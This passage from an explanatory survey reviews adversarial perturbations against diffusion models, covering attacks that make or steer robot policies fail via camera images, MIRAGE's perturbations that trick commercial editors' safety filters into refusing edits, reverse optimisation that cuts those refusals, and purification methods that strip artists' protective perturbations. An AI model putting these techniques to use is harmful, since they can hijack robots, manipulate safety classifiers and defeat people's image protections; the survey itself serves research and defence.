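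Another of the paper's tests makes it unlikely that the edits changed simply because the input did. When the program raised the denoising loss with the same latent adjustment and perceptual limit, the church pictures changed just as much, by 0.13, but the edits changed by only 0.08 instead of 0.33. The difference therefore came from the objective, which is good evidence that at least some of the earlier failures were due to weak attacks.

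However, Xue and Chen asked whether a perturbation makes the edits worse, judged mainly by FID, while Shih and colleagues asked whether it makes the edit differ from the edit of the clean picture. An LPIPS of 0.33 could mean a badly rendered church or a different but good one. The models also had no text prompt, so the results do not show whether an edit would have failed to follow an instruction.

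The effect was much smaller on DeepFloyd IF, a large model that takes prompts. *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* reports an LPIPS of 0.06 for the input and only 0.10 for the edit. A version of the score-distillation attack changed the edit by 0.36, but it also changed the input by 0.46, so it was far too visible to be useful. AtkPDM+ therefore poses little threat to the purifier built on DeepFloyd.

Latent models were also easier to attack with AtkPDM+. It changed their edits by 0.63 to 0.66, two to almost four times its effect on pixel-space models, with inputs about as visibly altered. The ratio is approximate because the editing settings may not have been identical. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on pixel-space models still give poorer visual results than attacks on latent ones. They summarize their work as showing that pixel-space denoising resists pixel-level perturbations but is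 susceptible to perceptual ones. This claim is narrower than their paper's title suggests, and it is compatible with most of what Xue and Chen measured.

### Camera images and robot policies

Diffusion models can also generate actions. A diffusion policy controls a robot by denoising a random sequence of movements into a useful one, guided by images from the robot's cameras. The noise applies only to the movements. The camera images pass through an image encoder and reach the denoiser without added noise, so any protection that noise might offer does not extend to them. DeContext exploits a similar route in image editors that receive a separate copy of the source picture.

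Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, adapted the denoising loss to this setting:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{k,n}\,\lVert n - n_\theta(\tau_k,\,k,\,I+\delta)\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the camera image and $\tau_k$ is a good sequence of movements with noise added up to step $k$. A targeted version replaces the good sequence with a harmful one and lowers the loss, so that the policy favours the harmful movements. In the experiments, the target sequence set every control value to 1. The perturbation budget was 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 8/255), and the attack ran 50 PGD steps for every new decision by the policy.

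The researchers tested policies with two kinds of denoiser, a transformer and a convolutional network (CNN), on six simulated tasks. The table shows the share of 50 attempts in which policies trained on skilled operators' demonstrations succeeded. For PushT, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a marked area, the table instead shows the average share of the area covered.

| Task | Transformer: clean | Random noise | Targeted attack | CNN: clean | Random noise | Targeted attack |
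|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 75% | 66% | 10% | 83% | 87% | 45% |
| Move a can | 92% | 88% | 0% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Lift a block | 100% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 92% | 82% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 54% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 86% | 84% | 0% | 88% | 84% | 0% |
| Hang up a tool | 86% | 82% | 0% | 80% | 72% | 0% |

Random noise of the same size made little difference, but the optimised perturbation made the transformer policies fail almost completely. The CNN policies were more robust on three tasks, and the one for lifting a block was unaffected. Task success is also a much clearer measure than the image scores, because each attempt to move the can either succeeds or fails.

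An attacker can prepare one fixed perturbation from the training demonstrations and add it to every frame, instead of computing a new one each time. This attack reduced the transformer policy's success rate to 8% on the can task and to zero on the nut, hammer and tool tasks. It hardly affected lifting, which still succeeded in 94% of attempts.

As with images, attacking one noise prediction was much faster than backpropagating through the whole denoising process. Against the transformer policy that lifts a block, the single-prediction attack took 1.3 seconds per decision, and the policy succeeded in only 2% of attempts. Attacking the whole process took about 67 seconds per decision, and the policy still succeeded in 52% of attempts, even though this attack directly optimised the movements. Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness of the full process makes it a poor target.

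One study attributes the weakness to the image encoder, based on a comparison of the encoder's output for 1,000 clean and perturbed images with two CNN policies. For the can policy, which the attack defeated, the perturbations shifted the features far more than random noise did. The shift was much smaller for the lifting policy, which withstood the attack. The denoiser receives the image only through these features, so any successful attack has to change them. The lifting result is more informative because the attack failed where it could not move the features much. This suggests that the encoder limits how well the attack works, although two policies are not enough to rule out an important role for the denoiser.

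A patch placed in the scene can work too. Chen and colleagues put a 6 cm square with an optimised pattern on the simulated table, and the CNN policy's success at moving the can fell from 98% to 16%. With a random pattern on the square, success was 90%. The same kind of patch had no effect on that architecture's ability to lift a block. The researchers did not test any of these attacks on a real robot.

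In June 2026, *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* extended attacks from making a policy fail to steering it. The attacker needs the policy's weights to prepare a set of perturbations in advance, each with a limit on how much it can change any pixel. The attacker must also be able to overlay one of them at a fixed place in each camera frame. They can then direct the robot while it is running by choosing among the perturbations on a keyboard.

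## Whether the effect carries over to other models and survives ordinary processing

In most of the tests so far, the image owner computed the perturbation on the same model that later processed the picture, and the picture reached that model unchanged. Owners who publish a picture on the web cannot rely on either condition, because the model user chooses the prompt, the task and the model, and websites and phones routinely compress and resize pictures.

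### Other prompts, tasks and models

A perturbation computed with one prompt still works with another if the prompts are similar. Attacks on the encoder use no prompt, so they aren't tied to one. For attacks on the denoiser, *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* tested photographs with five prompts each, all variations on the photograph's caption, computing the perturbation with one prompt and editing with another. The CLIP score, which measures how well the edit matches the prompt, was 34.7 for clean photographs, 29.9 for perturbed photographs edited with the original prompt and 28.3 for those edited with a new one, so changing the prompt did not weaken the attack. Less similar prompts can make a difference, as they did for AdvDM in Gu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3.

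The perturbations also transfer fairly easily to other tasks, because editing, inpainting and fine-tuning all begin by encoding the picture. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) used PhotoGuard and Mist against Hallo, a model that turns a portrait and a voice recording into a video of the person speaking. Although neither method was meant for video, they raised the FID of the results to 273 and 278, slightly more than Silencer-I (241), a method made for this task. Hallo builds on Stable Diffusion, so it probably uses the same encoder.

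Whether a perturbation transfers to another model depends on what the two models have in common. The next table gives CLIP scores from *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* for perturbations computed on one model and tested on four. A lower score means the edit matches the prompt less well.

| Perturbation | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
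| Gaussian noise | 34.1 | 34.2 | 31.8 | 34.0 |
| Encoder of 1.5 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| Encoder of 2.1 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 30.6 | 33.9 |
| Denoiser of 1.5 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 28.5 | 33.3 |
| Denoiser of 2.1 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
| Denoiser of InstructPix2Pix | 34.1 | 34.0 | 30.5 | 31.7 |

The two encoder rows are almost identical, as expected if the versions share an encoder, because the owner then attacks the same network both times. Calling this transfer to another model overstates how general the perturbation is.

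Attacks on the denoiser transferred less consistently. A perturbation computed on version 1.5 worked almost as well on version 2.1 as one computed on 2.1 itself, but a perturbation computed on 2.1 had little more effect on 1.5 than random noise. The paper concludes that version 2 inherited the defects of version 1 and added new ones. A simpler possibility is that version 2.1 is easier to disrupt by any means. Even the perturbation from InstructPix2Pix lowered version 2.1's score by 1.5 points, twice the drop for version 1.5. In either case, a shared encoder is not enough to make an attack on the denoiser transfer.

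Newer models also share encoders. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, perturbed photographs against the encoder shared by three FLUX.2 editors. The average LPIPS between edits of clean and perturbed photographs was 0.49 on the smallest editor and 0.44 on the largest, whose denoiser is eight times as large. Denoiser size therefore matters little for this attack, but the comparison did not include editors with a different encoder.

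### One pattern for every image

A perturbation computed for one picture usually does little for another, because the best direction in which to move each pixel depends on the picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most pictures. To find it, the owner minimises the average loss over a large collection:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell_{\text{inj}}(x+\delta)+\ell_{\text{sup}}(x+\delta)\big]$$

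*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* uses PGD to update a single $\delta$ over 20 passes through 10,000 captioned pictures. Changes that help on some pictures and hurt on others tend to cancel out. The loss has two terms. The first, $\ell_{\text{inj}}$, pulls the denoiser's cross-attention outputs towards those for a target picture, such as a tiger, and the second, $\ell_{\text{sup}}$, pushes them away from those for the clean picture. A version trained on synthetic jigsaw patterns with only the first term reached an LPIPS of 0.56 between edits, compared with 0.61 for the full method, so real pictures are not essential.

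The researchers trained the pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it on 500 generated pictures. The table gives the LPIPS between edits of clean and perturbed pictures.

| Editor | Universal pattern, 10/255 | PhotoGuard's encoder attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.606 | 0.584 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.604 | 0.545 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.660 | 0.634 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.527 | 0.509 |
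| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.467 | 0.452 |

Both perturbations had their weakest effect on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a transformer as its denoiser and a new encoder whose latents have 16 channels instead of four. Gu and colleagues, using different images and a budget of 8/255, measured an LPIPS of 0.28 on this model for random noise alone, so much of the 0.467 may not depend on the optimised pattern.

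The results for inpainting with FLUX.1 look stronger. On the pictures that Choi and colleagues collected to test DiffusionGuard, the universal pattern changed the results by 0.56 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.54 on FLUX, while DiffusionGuard's own effect dropped from 0.55 to 0.35. The universal pattern's effect on FLUX is surprising because it was trained on neither inpainting nor FLUX, but part of the effect may come from the way inpainting works. The editor reproduces the region that the user keeps, along with any perturbation in it, and this pattern is fairly visible. In the main test, the LPIPS between the perturbed pictures and the originals was 0.36. PSNR also gives a different ranking on FLUX. By that measure, DiffVax, a network trained to produce perturbations against inpainting, changed the results more than the universal pattern did (18.6 dB against 19.4 dB).

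Someone could subtract a known pattern, but the paper responds that training can produce many others, even for the same target. This helps only if owners use different patterns, which brings back some of the work that a universal pattern is meant to save.

### Commercial editors

Most people who want to edit a photograph can now use a commercial service that is better than the open models but keeps its weights secret. In *MIRAGE* (June 2026), Nasery, Kumar and colleagues tested whether existing perturbations work on three of these services: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. They perturbed 148 pictures, 100 from an editing benchmark and 48 photographs of people, with a budget of 16/255. For the earlier methods, they used an open FLUX.2 editor as the surrogate model. The table shows the share of edits that failed. A language model judged failure for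 the earlier methods, while for MIRAGE, the paper's own method, failure means the service refused the edit.

| Method | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, whole process | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The earlier methods hardly worked, including BlurGuard and TDAE, which are supposed to transfer. Some of the few failed edits were probably ordinary mistakes by the editing model, but the table has no row for clean images that would show how many.

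This is consistent with the 2023 reports of transfer between versions of Stable Diffusion, because those versions have much in common. A commercial editor may not share an encoder or denoiser with any public model. Glaze and MetaCloak worked on the commercial services scenario.gg and Replicate, but those services fine-tuned models on the pictures, probably starting from a version of Stable Diffusion.

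Estimating the gradient by querying a service would take thousands of requests, each lasting 15 to 30 seconds, and Nasery and colleagues put the cost at more than $50 per picture.

### MIRAGE

MIRAGE changes the image owner's goal to having the edit refused. Commercial editors run a safety filter on uploaded pictures and decline to edit those with prohibited content. MIRAGE perturbs an ordinary photograph so that the filter classifies it as sexually explicit, and the service then refuses to edit it, whatever the prompt.

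The filters are secret too, so MIRAGE uses eight open models as surrogates. Most are encoders in the style of CLIP, which place images and texts in a common space, and one is a moderation model, ShieldGemma 2. For the encoders, the method chooses a set $\mathcal{T}$ of explicit examples, five images and three descriptions, and raises the similarity

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{T}}\cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,F_i(y)\big)$$

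where $F_i$ is the $i$-th encoder. For ShieldGemma, it raises the model's own score for unsafe content. The program runs 5,000 PGD steps, which take 15 minutes for a 1024 × 1024 picture on an A40 graphics card. It processes both a shrunken copy of the whole picture and random crops at full resolution. The crops matter most for Grok, where they raised the refusal rate at 8/255 from 17% to 75%.

The task is now to change a specific classification label, and researchers have long known that perturbations computed on several classifiers often transfer to another. Filters for the same kind of content presumably rely on similar features. Nasery and colleagues also argue that companies would rather refuse a harmless picture than edit a prohibited one, which makes a false alarm easier to cause.

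The method needs a fairly large perturbation. On the 48 photographs of people, all three services refused every edit at 16/255. At 8/255 the refusal rates were 90% for GPT-Image-2, 75% for Gemini and 77% for Grok, and at 4/255 they were 50%, 17% and 23%. The refusal rate also depends on the type of prohibited content. When the examples showed violence instead of sex, Gemini refused only 27% of the photographs at 16/255, while Grok still refused 96%.

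The effect largely survived ordinary processing. All three services still refused every photograph after JPEG compression at quality 50, halving the size or a simulated screenshot. The perturbation probably survives because the program optimises it on shrunken copies while applying random blurring, resizing and compression. Square cropping combined with sharpening and a contrast change lowered the refusal rate to between 73% and 77%.

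A determined user has more effective ways around the protection. Running the optimisation in reverse with four open encoders cut refusals to between 6% and 11%, though it also degraded the pictures somewhat. Anyone who edits with an open model on their own computer avoids the filter altogether. Nasery and colleagues added a PhotoGuard term to cover that case, but show only a few example pictures. A provider can also change its filter at any time, and the results on Grok varied noticeably between early and mid-June. The protection may also cause problems for the photograph's owner, because a social network's filter might misclassify the photograph as explicit and block it. The experiments did not test this.

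### What resizing does to a fine pattern

To shrink a picture, a program replaces each group of neighbouring pixels with their average. For example, halving a picture's width and height turns four neighbouring pixels with brightness values of 120, 122, 121 and 121 into one pixel with the value 121. The table shows how this averaging affects perturbations that change each of the four values by 8.

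| Perturbation | Perturbed values | Average | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, −8, +8 | 128, 114, 113, 129 | 121 | 0 |
| +8, +8, −8, +8 | 128, 130, 113, 129 | 125 | +4 |
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | 128, 130, 129, 129 | 129 | +8 |

Shrinking an image by averaging blocks of pixels removes a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel but preserves one that is constant across each block. If each pixel changes by 8 levels in a random direction, the typical change that remains is 8 divided by the reduction factor, or 4 levels after halving each side and 1 after shrinking each side to an eighth. Guo and colleagues point out that PGD at full resolution produces nearly random noise because it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Image owners could use smoother patterns, but people notice those more easily.

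### JPEG compression and DCT-Shield

JPEG compression discards fine patterns in a different way. It first separates brightness from colour and usually halves the resolution of the colour channels, which averages neighbouring values as above. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a block $p$ as a sum of 64 wave patterns. The strength of each pattern is

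$$c_{uv}=\frac{k_u k_v}{4}\sum_{i,j=0}^{7}p_{ij}\,\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of the block, $k_0=1/\sqrt2$ and every other $k$ is 1. Larger values of $u$ and $v$ mean finer patterns. Finally, JPEG divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.

Most of the loss comes from this rounding. At quality 75, the standard step sizes for brightness run from about 5 for coarse patterns to about 60 for fine ones. In a smooth part of a photograph, the coefficients for fine patterns are close to zero. With a step of 50, a perturbation that changes such a coefficient by less than 25 has no effect, because the result rounds back to zero. If the perturbation randomly raises or lowers every brightness value by 8, a typical coefficient changes by only about 8. Rounding therefore removes nearly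 all of the perturbation's fine detail but leaves much of the coarse part.

*JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) showed within months of PhotoGuard's release that JPEG compression can defeat the tool's protection. In the paper's examples, the encoder attack stopped working somewhere between JPEG quality 95 and 85, and the attack on the whole diffusion process between 85 and 75. Most people would not notice the compression at these settings. The paper shows only a few pictures and reports no scores, but later methods had to deal with compression. It also criticises the compression test in *Glaze* for using only quality settings between 10 and 20. Compression that strong damages a painting so badly that it alone could explain a poor imitation.

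In their tests, edits of PhotoGuard pictures still failed after Gaussian blur, which does not quite fit the explanation in terms of fine patterns, since blur also removes fine detail. The edits may have failed because blur removes detail of the subject as well. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, JPEG helped much less than resizing. For the attack on the denoiser, compression raised the CLIP score only from 29.9 to 30.8, while random resizing and padding raised it to 33.8, close to the clean score of 34.7. The budget there was about 26/255, large enough for more of the perturbation to survive JPEG's rounding.

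Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-Shield*, responded by perturbing the rounded coefficients instead of the pixels. If $a$ is the set of rounded coefficients and $J^{-1}$ the process that turns them back into a picture, the method solves

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le1}\;\lVert\mathcal{E}\big(J^{-1}(a+\delta)\big)\rVert_2$$

The objective shrinks the latent towards zero. A budget of 1 lets each coefficient move by one whole step, so compressing the picture again with the same or smaller steps should leave the change in place. The method adds $\delta$ after the rounding because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would block backpropagation.

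The owner has to choose which JPEG quality to prepare the picture for. Preparing it for quality 85 should protect it at 85 and above. Preparing it for a lower quality covers stronger compression, but the quantization steps are larger, which makes the visible changes larger too.

Bala and colleagues tested DCT-Shield on 150 images with InstructPix2Pix. Without compression, it changed the edits about as much as PhotoGuard at 16/255 (LPIPS 0.684 against 0.679). The perturbed images had an FID of 35 from the originals, compared with 58 for PhotoGuard, although PhotoGuard had a slightly better PSNR. At JPEG qualities from 65 to 95, DCT-Shield's effect on the edits held up better than that of four earlier methods. It also held up better when the researchers cropped 64 pixels from each edge and enlarged the rest to the original size.

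### Photographs larger than the editor's input

Phone cameras commonly take photographs of 10 megapixels or more, while current editors work on 0.25 to about 4 megapixels. An editor therefore shrinks each side of a 12-megapixel photograph by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1. The photograph's owner does not know the factor, and the model user may not know that the photograph is resized at all.

To measure the effect of resizing, Guo and colleagues computed perturbations at full resolution on 2-megapixel photographs and edited the results with a FLUX.2 model. The LPIPS between clean and perturbed edits was 0.157 without resizing, 0.077 after halving each side and 0.044 after reducing each side to a third.

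An owner can instead compute the perturbation on a small copy and enlarge it, which gives a coarser pattern that suits one range of sizes. Another option is to resize the picture by a random factor at each PGD step, a technique called expectation over transformation. That protects well on average, but less well at the largest and smallest sizes. SRIM, the method Guo and colleagues propose, works on the size with the weakest protection:

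$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{s}\;\frac{\lVert\mathcal{E}(R_s(x+\delta))-\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\rVert_2}$$

Here $R_s$ shrinks each side by a factor $s$, and the fraction measures how far the latent has moved. Checking every size at every step would take too long, so the program picks about six sizes, records how far the latent last moved at each, and spends more of its steps on the sizes where it moved least.

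The methods were tested on 160 photographs of about 11 megapixels, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table shows the LPIPS between edits on the smallest FLUX.2 editor.

| Method | Sides ÷ 2 | Sides ÷ 4 | Sides ÷ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, computed at one megapixel | 0.222 | 0.168 | 0.097 |
| Mist, random sizes | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.192 |
| SRIM's loss, random sizes | 0.473 | 0.518 | 0.382 |
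| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.514 | 0.466 |

Most of SRIM's advantage over Mist comes from its loss, which pushes the latent away from its original position instead of towards a target. Concentrating on the image size where the attack is weakest helps mainly when images are shrunk the most. The similar but much weaker encoder attack in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* ran for 15 steps, compared with SRIM's 200, and used a different encoder.

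SRIM's perturbation is also more visible than Mist's after the picture is shrunk. At one megapixel, its LPIPS distance from the clean photograph was 0.21, compared with 0.15 for Mist with random sizes. When Guo and colleagues matched the methods for visibility, SRIM still had about twice the effect. On a subset of 40 photographs, JPEG compression of the shrunken picture at quality 75 cut SRIM's effect from 0.40 to 0.15 at the size where it was weakest. Like most editing studies, this one measured how much the edits changed, not how many failed.

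### Portraits after compression and resizing

Pictures often go through several kinds of processing in a row. Sun and colleagues added perturbations to 100 celebrity portraits, compressed the results at JPEG quality 75 and then halved their width and height. Two of the methods they tested target StarGAN, an older face editor that is not a diffusion model. The table gives the SSIM between the outputs from the perturbed and clean portraits, so a higher value means less of the perturbation's effect remains.

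| Task | Perturbation | Before processing | After processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing with StarGAN | Anti-Forgery | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Editing with StarGAN | DF-RAP | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Editing with diffusion models | FaceShield | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Editing with diffusion models | FaceLock | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Talking faces | AdvDM, loss lowered | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Talking faces | Mist | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Talking faces | PhotoGuard | 0.54 | 0.65 |
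| Talking faces | Silencer-I | 0.47 | 0.70 |

DF-RAP lost most of its effect, although its designers built it to withstand the compression that social networks apply. According to Sun and colleagues, it held up fairly well against JPEG alone but not against JPEG followed by resizing. The perturbations against talking faces also weakened clearly. For example, the FID of the videos fell from 278 to 126 for Mist.

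Sun and colleagues conclude that perturbations of this kind struggle to withstand such sequences, but their results for diffusion-based editing are less clear. FaceShield had little effect on the edits even before processing, so there was little to lose, and FaceLock kept most of its effect. The comparison may overstate how much survives, because the clean portraits had not gone through the same compression and resizing, and some of the remaining difference between the outputs comes from that processing.

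## Diffusion denoisers as tools for removing perturbations

Compression and resizing weaken a perturbation incidentally, but a model user who suspects that a picture carries one can also try to remove it deliberately. A diffusion model is an obvious tool for this because it makes pictures by removing noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method, DiffPure, to protect image classifiers. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the suspect picture $x+\delta$ up to a chosen step $t$, then uses a pretrained denoiser to turn the result into a finished picture $\hat x$. This is SDEdit without an editing instruction. The purifier needs no information about the perturbation or the targeted model, so one purifier can work against many kinds of perturbation.

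### Erasing the pattern but keeping the picture

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes clean and perturbed pictures harder to tell apart, in the sense that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noised clean pictures and the noised perturbed ones never rises as $t$ grows. The theorem does not give the size of the change. In the light edit considered earlier, a full-budget pattern was still almost 100 times as large as the noise in its direction. Much of the removal must therefore happen during denoising, when the network replaces whatever looks unlike a clean picture.

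The noise also destroys detail, which the denoiser can only guess at. In the notation used here, Nie and colleagues show that with high probability

$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert + C_1\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}} + C_2\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on the amount of noise. Both of the last two terms start at zero and grow as the program adds noise, so too much of it can carry the result far from the original. The term $\lVert\delta\rVert$ stays the same throughout. The bound therefore describes the loss of detail but gives no evidence that the perturbation disappears.

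In one test on CIFAR10's small pictures, slightly more noise raised a classifier's accuracy on perturbed pictures from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 91.0% to 89.0%. With much more noise, accuracy on perturbed pictures fell as well, because the subject became hard to recognise.

How much detail a purifier can safely remove depends on what the picture is for. A classifier needs only enough detail to identify the kind of object. Someone imitating a painter needs the brushwork preserved, and someone personalising a model on a face needs the features that make the person recognisable. A later variant, GrIDPure, is designed to preserve more of this detail by dividing the picture into overlapping tiles and purifying each one lightly several times.

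### Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth after purification

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind tested whether purification defeats the protection tools that artists rely on. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists and protected 18 pictures by each with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the pictures and generated images for ten prompts per artist.

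Hönig and colleagues tried four ways of removing perturbations. One only added Gaussian noise, and another was DiffPure with a latent diffusion model as the purifier. A third, noisy upscaling, added noise and then ran a diffusion model made for enlarging pictures. The last, IMPRESS++, was a more elaborate optimisation that requires a model's weights. The Glaze team had already tested a method similar to noisy upscaling, with JPEG compression in place of the noise, and reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the compression artefacts. It handled added noise much better because its developers had trained it on noisy pictures.

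Raters recruited online then compared pairs of images. One image came from a model trained on protected pictures, usually after removal, and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected pictures. Five raters judged each pair for quality and five for closeness to the artist's style. The success rate for an artist is the share of votes for the image from protected art:

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{raters}}\mathbb{1}[\text{image from protected art preferred}]$$

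At 50%, the protection makes no difference. At 0%, imitations of protected art always look worse.

Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that an earlier purifier, IMPRESS, had little effect for artists who were not already famous. Added noise and DiffPure also weakened the protections considerably, and IMPRESS++ had no clear advantage over the simpler methods.

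Hönig and colleagues describe the output of their best methods as indistinguishable, on average, from imitations of unprotected art. This slightly overstates the result for any single method, since a rate of about 43% over hundreds of votes probably reflects a small remaining difference. Their "best-of-4" score, which uses the most successful of the four methods for each image, always beats the unprotected baseline. Part of that lead comes from the selection, because the best of four equally good imitations would also tend to beat a single one, but a real imitator can select in the same way.

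The raters were not artists. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay people are the potential customers, so their judgement affects an artist's income. This argument is fair for harm to sales, but lay raters may miss losses of style that a painter would notice.

Glaze also did badly when nobody tried to remove it. Raters preferred the imitation of Glazed art in 30% of comparisons, whereas the Glaze team's own results imply at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to their fine-tuning script, which is widely used but differs slightly from the Glaze team's. Sensitivity to the fine-tuning script might also partly explain why Januseva and Zarina found a weak effect at Glaze's default setting.

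Results varied widely between artists. Removal worked worst for artists whose style the model imitated poorly even from unprotected pictures, so some of the apparent protection was the model's inability to copy the style. An artist cannot check beforehand whether this is true of their own work.

### Portraits after purification

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile by Design*, asked the same question about photographs of faces. They tested Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC, *Disrupting Diffusion* and HF-ADB, a variant of Anti-DreamBooth that puts stronger perturbations in finely detailed areas. They cleaned the perturbed photographs with DiffPure, GrIDPure or a pair of conventional filters that smooth a picture but keep its edges, then trained a DreamBooth model on the results. The table gives the identity score for a plain photo prompt and the share of outputs without a detectable face for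 a portrait prompt. Training on unperturbed photographs gave 0.69 and 13%.

| Protection | Cleaning | Identity | No face found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | None | 0.40 | 90% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Filters | 0.55 | 30% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | DiffPure | 0.61 | 30% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | GrIDPure | 0.66 | 20% |
| SimAC | None | 0.50 | 100% |
| SimAC | Filters | 0.71 | 13% |
| SimAC | DiffPure | 0.66 | 23% |
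| SimAC | GrIDPure | 0.67 | 30% |
| *Disrupting Diffusion* | None | 0.57 | 87% |
| *Disrupting Diffusion* | Filters | 0.70 | 17% |
| *Disrupting Diffusion* | DiffPure | 0.67 | 23% |
| *Disrupting Diffusion* | GrIDPure | 0.67 | 13% |
| HF-ADB | None | 0.65 | 13% |
| HF-ADB | Filters | 0.65 | 10% |
| HF-ADB | DiffPure | 0.64 | 17% |
| HF-ADB | GrIDPure | 0.63 | 26% |

Filters that use no machine learning undid SimAC and *Disrupting Diffusion*. Against Anti-DreamBooth, the same filters recovered only about half of the lost identity score and the faces were still poor in quality, so the diffusion purifiers were clearly better. DiffPure took a little over four seconds per photograph.

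HF-ADB's perturbation was the hardest to remove, but it gave almost no protection even before purification. A perturbation can survive purification without harming the model, so survival alone is a poor measure of protection.

These figures are for one person, with 30 generated images per prompt, so small differences between the purifiers are meaningless. Chen and colleagues report the same trend for the other people they tested. The large changes, such as the drop from 100% missing faces to 13%, are much too large to be due to chance in 30 images.

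### Ordinary image models as denoisers

By February 2026, removing protective perturbations no longer required a purpose-built purifier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah et al., 2026) prompted general image-to-image models with a short instruction to remove noise from protected images. It tested four open diffusion models and one commercial model from OpenAI, without adapting any of them to the protection.

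The study tests six protection schemes in eight cases. Three cases concern the imitation of artistic styles. The others cover watermarks, marks for tracing which pictures went into a personalised model, and a perturbation against face editing with an older type of generator. Four cases also compared the general models with removal tools designed for the particular protection, including noisy upscaling and LightShed, and the general models did better. A user study on Mist found that the cleaned pictures kept their quality and style.

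Larger and newer models removed more of the perturbation, which is bad for image owners because the models keep improving. For the first four cases, Pleimling and colleagues report results from the best of eight wordings of the instruction. A model user without the original picture could not compare results against it to choose the wording, so these figures may slightly overstate what a first attempt would achieve.

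The success of latent diffusion models here seems to contradict Xue and Chen, who found that purifying images with a latent diffusion model did not reduce AdvDM's effect. The choice of purifier likely explains the difference. If the purifier shares an encoder with the model that the owner attacked, the perturbation distorts the purifier's latents too. Newer models often have different encoders, so the perturbation may affect them little more than faint noise would.

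Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make protective perturbations that survive their denoiser. They included the denoiser in the optimisation of two kinds of perturbation, but it still removed both. They consider broad, low-frequency patterns the most promising direction, based on a watermark called VINE that uses them, but a barely noticeable crop destroyed that watermark.

### The disadvantage of publishing first

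Hönig and colleagues argue that better engineering cannot make protective perturbations reliable, because the image owner must choose a perturbation before publishing and cannot change it afterward. The model user can wait and choose a removal or training method designed to defeat it. A reliable perturbation would therefore have to withstand methods that do not exist yet. The perturbations tested in the study failed against methods that were available when the protection tools were released.

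They add that a protection tool has to work for every artist, but an imitator can succeed by picking artists for whom it fails. They also warn that weak protection can do harm because an artist who trusts it may publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Many people could be in this position. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers helped find weaknesses in both tools, reports that Glaze and Nightshade have almost nine million downloads.

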